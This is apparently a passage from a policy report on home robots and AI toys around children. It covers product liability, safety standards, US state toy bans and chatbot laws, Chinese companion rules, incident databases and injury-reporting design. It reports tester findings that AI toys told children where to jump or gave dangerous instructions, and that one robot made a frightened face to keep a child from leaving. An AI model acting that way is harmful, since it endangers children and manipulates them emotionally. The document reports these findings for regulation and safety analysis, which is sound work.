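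Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A child who cries for a week because an update changed a companion robot's personality would probably get nothing. The 1985 rules still apply to a robot that went on the market on or before 9 December 2026, even if the maker retrains it in 2028.

### What the standards test

Standards turn broad legal duties into tests. They are usually voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

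| Standard | Robots it covers | What it deals with | Children | Learning after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Collisions, stability, batteries, stopping and wrong autonomous decisions | Possible bystanders, but no child force limits | No procedure for retrained policies |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots, among others | Fire, electric shock, moving parts, stability and contact with people | Includes robots used around children | No known procedure for frequent retraining |
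| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Falls and safe stopping | Not intended for homes | Too early to judge |

ISO 13482 is the safety standard that best fits a home humanoid. It requires makers to keep the risk from wrong autonomous decisions acceptable, but ISO published it years before robots ran on vision-language-action models. It covers personal care robots and excludes toys. ISO has been revising it, and drafts extend it to service robots generally. UL 3300, from an American safety organisation, covers a wider range of consumer robots. A certificate under either standard applies to the design the laboratory examined, so the maker and the laboratory have to agree which updates need a new examination.

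The project on balancing robots covers falls after a loss of power, but only in industry. A home version would need tests with child-sized dummies and clutter on the floor.

IEC 60335-1, the international safety standard for household appliances, generally doesn't take account of children playing with an appliance. That may be tolerable for a washing machine, but play is one of the main things to test in a robot that follows a four-year-old around the house.

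### American safety law after a sale

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) doesn't approve most products before they go on sale. Its main power is over products already on sale. If it finds that a defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, it can order the company to stop selling the product, warn owners, and repair it, replace it or refund the price. To judge the risk, it considers the pattern of the defect, the number of products and the severity of the injuries. Makers must also report dangerous defects.

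A software update can be part of a recall remedy. When Peloton recalled its Tread+ treadmill in 2021 after a child's death, it also added a passcode lock through an update. The CPSC could presumably treat a dangerous robot update as a defect, but no public case seems to have tested whether it could do the same for a control policy that changed through learning.

Children's products get more scrutiny before sale than other products. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a children's product as one designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger. An independent laboratory must test such a product against the applicable rules, and test it again if the maker materially changes the design. A humanoid sold to adults for housework isn't a children's product, even if children live with it. The mandatory toy standard covers hazards such as small parts and batteries, so a toy could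 pass even if it tells children where to find knives.

The US Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. That definition does not easily cover a toy that makes a child feel guilty about going to bed. State law governs most injury lawsuits, which are also limited because courts usually judge a design as it was at the time of sale. Many states do, however, expect makers to warn about dangers they discover later.

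### The toy bans in California and New York

Two states have responded to AI toys with bans that last several years. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling any toy that includes a "companion chatbot". Under the law, a toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Under the state's usual timetable for new laws, the ban starts on 1 January 2027. It ends on 1 January 2031.

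SB 867 uses the same penalties as California's existing chatbot law. Under that law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, someone who suffers an injury can sue for an order to stop the violation and for damages of either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar ban on 24 November. It takes effect on 22 February 2027 and expires five years later. Because it would not be in force for the holidays, Hochul warned parents to choose toys carefully (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that a toy hurt anyone (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9408--A*).

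New York borrows its definition of a toy from federal law. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code defines a children's toy as a product that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child aged 12 or younger to play with. Federal law also considers how the company advertises the product and what buyers commonly think it is for, so a "not for children" label wouldn't by itself exclude a product from the definition.

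New York's definition of the chatbot is narrower than California's. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The section joins these conditions with "and", so a system must meet all three. A maker could stop a banned teddy bear from asking how the child feels and argue that the bear is now legal, even though it might still explain how to light a match.

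### Testing the bans on other robots

The bans fit a talking teddy bear well. They fit other machines that talk to the same child much less well.

| Product | California's ban | New York's ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI teddy bear for five-year-olds that remembers them and asks about their feelings | Applies | Applies |
| The same bear without a memory | Arguable | Doesn't apply |
| Toy robot with a companion chatbot, for 14-year-olds | Applies | Doesn't apply |
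| Humanoid sold to adults for chores, which chats with their five-year-old every day | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Ordinary doll that gains a chatbot through an update after sale | Unclear | Unclear |

A humanoid such as NEO could meet California's definition of a companion chatbot, since 1X has announced that it will remember earlier conversations. But it isn't a toy unless its maker designs or markets it for play. Advertising that showed children playing with the robot could weaken the argument that it isn't a toy. New York's definition of an AI companion excludes systems designed and marketed primarily to improve efficiency, which could well exclude a robot that does the laundry while the family is out.

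A family's robot might know far more about a child than a toy does, follow the child from room to room, and be strong enough to hold a door shut. Regulating it more leniently than a plush toy makes sense only if the benefits of its housework justify the risk, and neither ban requires anyone to show that they do.

Both bans cover making, selling and distributing toys, but they don't clearly cover changing a toy after sale. If a company sells a plain doll today and adds a companion chatbot through an update next year, it could argue that it never sold a toy containing one, though a court might treat the update as part of making or distributing the toy. The bans also don't clearly stop a company from running or updating AI toys that families already own. Lawmakers could fix both problems by prohibiting companies from supplying a companion chatbot for a children's toy, whether before or after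 sale.

### Chatbot laws that follow the conversation

Both states also passed chatbot laws for minors in 2026, and whether these apply depends less on the product that contains the chatbot. New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses to writing or speech. It omits the efficiency exclusion and exempts assistants for practical tasks only if they can't respond on other subjects. The law would therefore cover a humanoid that folds towels and also discusses dinosaurs.

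The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Among other things, a system may not suggest to a minor that it is alive or has human emotions, make emotional appeals, flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or produce sexually explicit material. Testers have found several of these problems in AI toys. Miko 3 made a frightened face when a user wanted to leave, which would probably count as suggesting an emotion, though the law refers to "outputs" without specifying whether they include a robot's expressions and movements.

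A company can offer these features only to users it has verified are adults. This is awkward for a robot that a household shares, because a mother may prove her age when she sets up the account, but her son can start talking to the robot a minute later. Unless the robot can reliably tell them apart, the simplest way to comply is to remove the features for everyone.

One rule bars the system from using health or personal information that it got from the child more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would make it harder for a robot to exploit a child's loneliness, but it could also cause an accident. If a girl tells the robot on Monday that nuts make her ill and asks for peanut butter on Tuesday, the robot would break the rule by using what she said. Parents could avoid this by entering the allergy themselves, since the rule covers only information that came from the user.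 A better law would make an exception for preventing physical harm.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft, with much the same definition, covered far more systems than the state's existing definition of an AI companion. The definition is that broad, but a narrower one would again exclude the family humanoid. A policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) raised a more troubling problem, that several of the banned features are broadly worded or undefined. For example, a toy that tells a child "great drawing!" might violate the ban on flattery.

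California's SB 1119 sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law, which OpenAI supported, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT.

The law's most important requirement for learning robots takes effect on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot, a company must assess and document the chatbot's risks to minors, according to the summary published by CalMatters (2026). Independent auditors must check the company's compliance and certify their results under penalty of perjury. Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm. A California State Senate press release also lists the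 assessment of modified chatbots among the law's main requirements.

This is the closest either state comes to requiring a release gate. How strict the requirement is depends largely on what counts as substantial, and on whether a company has to compare each version with the last fully assessed version or only with the previous one. The law concerns chatbots, so it probably would not cover a retrained policy that changed how fast the robot's arm moved.

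The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten more states that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar technology by June.

### The argument over banning AI toys

Supporters of the bans think that companies are selling a new kind of product to young children before anyone knows how to make it safe. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes how a tester told a Miko robot about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. Supporters also worry that always-available toys will take time away from friends and family, and that children under five can't tell AI from a person.

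The California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* quotes Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 867, as wanting a pause on AI toys so that the state has time to get the protections right. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues against the ban because it would remove manufacturers' reason to compete on safety, since a toy with strong filters and parental controls would be as illegal as one with neither. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, points out that California usually regulates toys by identifying hazards and setting standards. It also warns that the ban could cover educational products, and that lawmakers will be no closer to a standard when the ban ends. The foundation was commenting on a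 March draft that covered products for children under 18. Lawmakers later lowered the age to 16.

Its complaint that foreign companies will continue despite California's law is weaker, because the ban covers all toys sold in the state, including imports. The argument about incentives is stronger. Kumma's limits improved while the toy was legal to sell, though only after public testing and after OpenAI suspended the toy's maker. The Alilo bunny also went through public testing, but it failed again.

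The promised study of the problem during the ban is also not guaranteed. Gounardes's office described a task force from several state agencies that would examine the risks while New York's ban was in force. The first draft in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) had a section for an interagency study, but lawmakers removed it in the next version, and the bill passed without it. California's ban has no such section either, so lawmakers could face the same choice in 2031 with little new evidence.

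A short ban is defensible for toys aimed at the youngest children, because the benefits are unproven and the failures are well documented. It would be much easier to defend if the states used the time to fund research and write a test. They could, for example, end the ban early if a toy passes several hundred hour-long test conversations run by an independent laboratory, and passes again after each change of language model. This would restore the incentive the Reason Foundation wants without putting untested toys in bedrooms.

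### China's rules on emotional companions

China directly regulates emotional relationships between people and AI. Its rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, took effect in July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have banned emotional manipulation. It would also have required services to provide an easy way to leave a conversation, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

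The Chinese draft gave older people more attention than the American laws do. It required services to help older users name an emergency contact and prohibited services from imitating those users' relatives. A robot could not, for example, speak to a widow in her late husband's voice. This approach suits companion robots because it doesn't depend on whether the product is a toy. But a reminder after two hours or a consent form does little for a lonely person who wants to continue.

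### Which rules reach which hazards

The rules described here cover drift least. Several EU laws require makers to consider learning, and the liability directive makes them liable if it goes wrong, but no rule sets physical safety tests that every retrained control policy must pass before it reaches a home. More rules address manipulation, and most of those are for children. They protect an 80-year-old American who lives with a companion robot far less than they protect a 12-year-old.

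| Hazard | European Union | United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | General product safety rules; Machinery Regulation from January 2027, unless the robot is a household appliance; compensation after an injury | CPSC recalls and injury lawsuits | No force limits based on measurements of children |
| Drift | Duty to assess learning functions; Machinery Regulation's limits and logs, with the same exception; liability for updates; high-risk AI duties from 2027 and 2028 | CPSC action if drift creates a risk of injury; California's assessments of modified chatbots from July 2027 | No fixed safety trials for each new policy |
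| Manipulation | AI Act's ban, if significant harm is likely; new toy rules from 2030 | California's and New York's toy bans and chatbot laws for minors | Weak protection for older people, and for children whose robot isn't legally a toy outside the states with chatbot laws |
| Intrusion | Radio equipment security rules now; most of the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; GDPR | COPPA for children's data; state privacy and device-security laws | No general federal security standard for home robots |

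## What incident records show about robots and children

There seems to be no confirmed case of a home robot injuring a child because of something it learned after sale. This is only weak reassurance, because few learning robots are in homes yet and existing injury records weren't designed to detect such cases.

### What each record contains

The best injury data come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the CPSC runs in about 100 American hospitals. Staff read emergency department records and pick out injuries linked to consumer products. For each one, they record the patient's age, the diagnosis, the body part injured, where the injury happened, a product code and a sentence or two about what happened. The hospitals are a random sample of the roughly 5,000 in the country that have emergency departments, so the CPSC can weight each case and add up the weights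 to estimate a national total.

Estimating injuries from a sample of hospitals works well for common products such as bunk beds, but badly for rare ones. Suppose that robots injured 30 American children in a year seriously enough for emergency care, and that each child had a 2% chance of going to a hospital in the sample. There would be about a 55% chance ($0.98^{30}$) that NEISS recorded none of them. The CPSC also treats a national estimate as unreliable if it is based on fewer than 20 cases or is below 1,200 injuries. A type of robot could therefore injure hundreds of people a year, and there would still be no reliable national estimate.

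NEISS has codes for vacuum cleaners and toys but none for home humanoids. To count injuries involving home robots, a researcher would have to search the short case descriptions for words such as "robot" and "Roomba", then exclude cases in which a child tripped over a plastic robot or fell while wearing a robot costume. No agency appears to have published such a count.

SaferProducts.gov, also run by the CPSC, takes reports from parents, doctors, childcare workers and others. It accepts reports of risks as well as injuries, so a parent could report that a robot nearly dropped a pan on a baby. The CPSC sends each eligible report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it ten working days later, without guaranteeing that it is accurate. A search for "robot vacuum" there finds only incidents reported by people who knew about the site and chose to use it.

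Safety Gate, the European Union's alert system, lists dangerous products that national authorities have acted against. It had 4,137 alerts in 2024, each identifying the product, the risk and the action taken. The number of alerts isn't a count of injuries, because an alert may cover a model that has hurt nobody, and accidents that led to no official action aren't included.

The other two records rely mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database is a public collection to which anyone can submit reports. Its editors group reports of the same event under one number and list who developed the system, who used it and who was harmed. The OECD's monitor, described in *AIM*, gathers news automatically and uses AI to write the summaries and labels. It had about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. Its labels include the type of harm, which can be psychological, and sometimes how autonomously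 the system was acting.

### Searching for robots and toys

Entries about home robots and AI toys in the two news-based records mostly concern privacy and conversation. The counts below are minimums, because different search terms turn up different entries.

| Subject | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuums | At least 2 (2024 and 2026) | At least 7 (July 2023 to March 2026) |
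| AI toys | At least 1 (November 2025) | At least 2 (August and November 2025) |
| Humanoids that struck a child | At least 1 (June 2026) | At least 2 (March and August 2026) |

None of these entries describes a robot physically injuring a child at home.

The seven vacuum entries in the OECD monitor describe fewer than seven events. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) and *Robot Vacuum AI Security Flaw Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) appear to describe the same flaw, three weeks apart. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Data Leak Exposes User Privacy Risks* (2023) and *Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Roomba’s Home Privacy Breach* (2024) both seem to be about the leaked Roomba images from 2020. Counting entries by year would therefore show one leak of vacuum images in 2023 and another in 2024.

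The AI Incident Database sometimes groups separate failures into one incident, whereas the OECD monitor counts one company's flaw twice. The database's *Kumma* entry combines products from three companies, FoloToy, Miko and Character.AI, and its entry on hacked Ecovacs vacuums covers homes in several cities.

AI-written summaries can also make test findings look like incidents involving children. According to OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), the Kumma bear gave children dangerous instructions. However, US PIRG discovered these instructions in tests, and the entry names no child who received them. A tester's finding is a good reason to withdraw a toy, but it should not be included in a count of harmed children.

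Tags are also an unreliable way to find incidents. In June 2026, the AI Incident Database's "Robotics" tag listed only one incident, although the database includes a 2016 case in which a security robot hit a toddler.

Editors' interests also affect the totals. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. About 15 concerned faked media in Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to work backwards through the local news there. Another 18 involved physical systems, but at least 16 of those did not involve home robots, including nine about robotaxis. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. If an editor spent a month on local reports of robot accidents, the number of recorded robot incidents could jump even if robots were no more dangerous than before.

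### Children hurt by robots in public

The most serious recent case took nine months to attract wide attention. On 12 November 2025, a five-year-old girl was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, with her kindergarten when a Unitree humanoid robot kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that staff were still rehearsing the show, which hadn't opened to the public.

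The museum blamed an operator for misjudging the safe distance and misusing the controls. There was no barrier. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but 中国新闻周刊 reports that nobody produced them. The company running the museum's shows later settled with the family. The museum opened its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident, and performances were still running in August 2026.

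OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The museum's account points to a human mistake, so the entry could mislead anyone using it to study autonomous robots. Its August 2026 date also puts the accident in the wrong year.

On 21 March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing inside a cordoned area in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arms. According to NDTV (2026), it was probably a Unitree G1, which weighs about 35 kg. The robot continued its programmed routine as handlers pulled it away. The boy does not seem to have been badly hurt. OECD attributes the accident to a failure to detect the child, but a robot replaying a dance may not have had person detection running. OECD's entry also mentions that experts have called for compulsory collision avoidance in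 public robots.

The third Chinese case happened on 1 June 2026, during a Children's Day event at a botanical garden in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. A humanoid in a clown wig, again probably a G1, performed a spinning kick and struck a small boy in the stomach, and the boy crouched down in pain. The organisers said he had no serious injuries and didn't need a hospital stay (Kowal, 2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*).

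Accounts of the cause differ. Kowal describes a pre-programmed kung fu routine, while the parents said staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster. Both could be true, since a person with a remote control can start a stored routine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the exact cause is unknown and there were no clear barriers between the robot and the children. The boy's mother complained that staff were slow to react, and TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the parents went to the police. Commentators called for buffer zones at future shows.

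A robot can injure a child who doesn't follow the rules for using it, as happened at a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022. A robot arm was playing several children at once. A seven-year-old boy reached for the board before the arm had finished its turn, and the arm broke his finger by trapping it against the board. Adults had to free him, and he finished the tournament in a cast.

Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had hurried and that the robot needed time to respond. Another chess official said the child had broken the safety rules. These explanations aren't much of a defence, because designers should expect a seven-year-old to move too soon. The robot also failed to release him by itself, a failure that the clamping limits for industrial robots are meant to prevent.

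In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot weighing about 136 kg hit a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The boy's parents told local television that it knocked him down and ran over his foot, which was swollen and scraped but not broken. Knightscope said the robot swerved to avoid him, but he ran backwards into it, and it then stopped. The company apologised and the shopping centre temporarily withdrew its robots. Nobody outside the company could check which account was right without the robot's data.

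All five accidents happened in public places, and no report suggests that learning after deployment contributed to any of them. They are evidence about barriers, detecting children and getting robots to release trapped fingers, but not about how a robot's behavior drifts as it learns. The usual advice after the Chinese accidents was to keep children behind a barrier with an attendant watching, which can't work for a robot that folds laundry in the living room.

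At least one well-known physical accident with a home robot involved an adult. In 2015, a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. As far as anyone has reported, learning played no part in that accident either.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the hours during which they could have happened. Suppose robots spend $H$ hours running near children, and people report a share $r$ of the injuries. If the records contain $x$ injuries, the estimated rate is

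$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{x}{rH}$$

The public records give only a rough value for $x$. No maker publishes $H$ for home robots near children, and nobody has measured $r$.

If 10,000 robots each run for three hours a day around children, they accumulate about 11 million hours in a year. If the records show no injuries and people report every injury, the true rate is probably below $3/H$, where $H$ is the total number of hours, or 0.27 per million hours. But nobody knows what share of injuries people report. If they report one in ten, the same empty record is compatible with a rate of up to 2.7 per million hours, and if they report one in a hundred, up to 27.

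Publicity makes $r$ vary from case to case. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports on the toddler with the scraped foot in Palo Alto, five on the boy in Urumqi, and no sign that the girl in Xiangyang got comparable attention in the nine months after she lost her teeth. Accidents at shows happen in front of spectators with phones, but a parent may be the only witness when a child falls over a robot in a hallway. The database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a chart of how long incidents take to be reported, but it omits incidents that nobody reported. MIT researchers who classify the database's contents warn that voluntary reporting makes it a biased sample.

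Even a complete count could hide a dangerous update, because none of the records has a standard field for the software version or for what a robot has learned. If robots of one model injured two children in the nine months before an update and eight in the three months after it, the monthly rate would have risen twelvefold, from 0.22 to 2.7, but an analyst who didn't know the version would see only ten injuries in a year.

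Psychological harm is even harder to count. Hospital data would include a child's distress only if it led to emergency care and somebody linked it to the product, so the children who cried when their Moxie robots shut down would almost certainly be missing. The OECD monitor has a label for psychological harm, but it includes only incidents reported in the news. The hacked Ecovacs vacuum in Minnesota was covered in the news, including in PCMag's *Hackers Made Robot Vacuums Shout Racist Slurs in Their Owners’ Homes* (2024), but the AI Incident Database classifies the case under privacy and security, so someone searching for cases of frightened children might miss it.

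### Who has to report an injury

Makers know far more than newspapers do, and the law sometimes requires them to share it.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or a breach of certain safety rules | 24 hours after obtaining reportable information, with up to 10 working days to investigate whether it is reportable |
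| EU General Product Safety Regulation, article 20 | The manufacturer; importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer what they know | A death or serious harm to someone's health or safety linked to using the product | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights obligations | Usually 15 days at most, or 10 after a death |

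The American duty to report can apply even when no one has been hurt. If a maker's logs show that robots running a new policy have twice dropped a hot pan beside a toddler, the maker may have to report this. But the CPSC generally keeps these reports confidential unless it takes action or the company agrees to publication, so they seldom help outside researchers.

Europe's duty to report accidents applies to toys, machinery and other consumer products, so a maker can't avoid it by arguing over how a humanoid is classified. It covers only serious harm, not bruises or near misses. The maker must give the product's type and identification number and, if known, the circumstances of the accident. A notification could therefore meet the legal minimum without identifying the software that caused the accident.

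The AI Act has the most useful rule for learning robots. Before telling the authorities about a serious incident, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for the cause. A robot that keeps training after hurting someone might destroy the evidence overnight. In practice, this duty will not apply until the postponed rules on high-risk systems do, and many home robots may never count as high-risk.

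None of these rules requires parents to report anything. Rules for robots in public places also have gaps. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want China to require accident reports for robots in shopping centres, schools and tourist sites, and to set common standards for training operators.

### What a useful report would contain

A useful report needs enough information to reconstruct the accident, identify the exact software and calculate a rate. The table lists the minimum. The middle column covers an invented accident in a home, and the last column covers Xiangyang, using published reports.

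| What to record | Invented home accident | Xiangyang, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and task | Tuesday, 4:10 pm, hallway, carrying laundry | 12 November, science museum, rehearsing a show |
| Person and harm | Child of 3, knocked over; bruised forehead, afraid of the robot for two weeks | Girl of 5, kicked in the face; four teeth lost, three stitches |
| Who was in control | The robot's own policy; no remote operator | An operator, according to the museum |
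| Model and software | Model, fingerprint of the weights, safety layer version; updated 4 days earlier | Unitree humanoid; version not reported |
| Learning and memory | No training on board; no stored notes used | Not reported |
| What the robot sensed and did | Moving at 0.6 m/s; detected the child 0.4 seconds before contact; needed 0.7 seconds to stop | Kicked; sensor data not reported |
| Hours in use | 60,000 hours on this version across 5,000 robots | Not reported |
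| Response | Parent pressed stop; maker saved the software and logs | Settlement; shows continued |

Parents can report the time, place and injury, but they can't be expected to know the fingerprint that identifies the robot's exact model weights. When the robot hits someone or anyone presses stop, it should automatically save the technical details, including the notes it had retrieved from memory, and stop learning until the maker has a copy of them. The maker can restrict the video to investigators and put only measurements in the shared report, to protect the child's privacy.

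In the invented case, the sensor data already show that the robot hit the child because it needed 0.3 seconds more than it had. The maker then checks whether the update was the cause. Robots running version 4.2 have knocked over three children in 60,000 hours, while those running the previous version knocked over five in 900,000 hours. That is 50 per million hours compared with 5.6, or nine times the rate.

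Three accidents is a small number, so the difference might be luck. The new version accounts for 6.25% of the total hours. If both versions were equally dangerous, the chance that at least three of the eight accidents would fall in those hours is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, 0.0625^k\, 0.9375^{8-k} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1%. The comparison assumes that families report falls equally often under both versions and that the children were just as active. School holidays could break the second assumption, and news of the first accident could break the first. Still, a 1% chance is more than enough reason to stop the rollout and return the robots to the old version while engineers look for the cause.

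After an accident with a child, the robot's logs can help its maker find the cause. Suppose they show that the old version walked down hallways at 0.4 m/s and the new one walks at 0.6 m/s. The new policy learned the higher speed from recordings of robots finishing chores quickly, without anyone choosing it. The maker can now add a child stepping into a hallway to its release tests and set a lower speed limit in the safety layer. A hospital record of the same accident would read something like "3-year-old fell at home, bruised forehead", with no mention of the robot, and would exist only if the parents had taken the child to a hospital.
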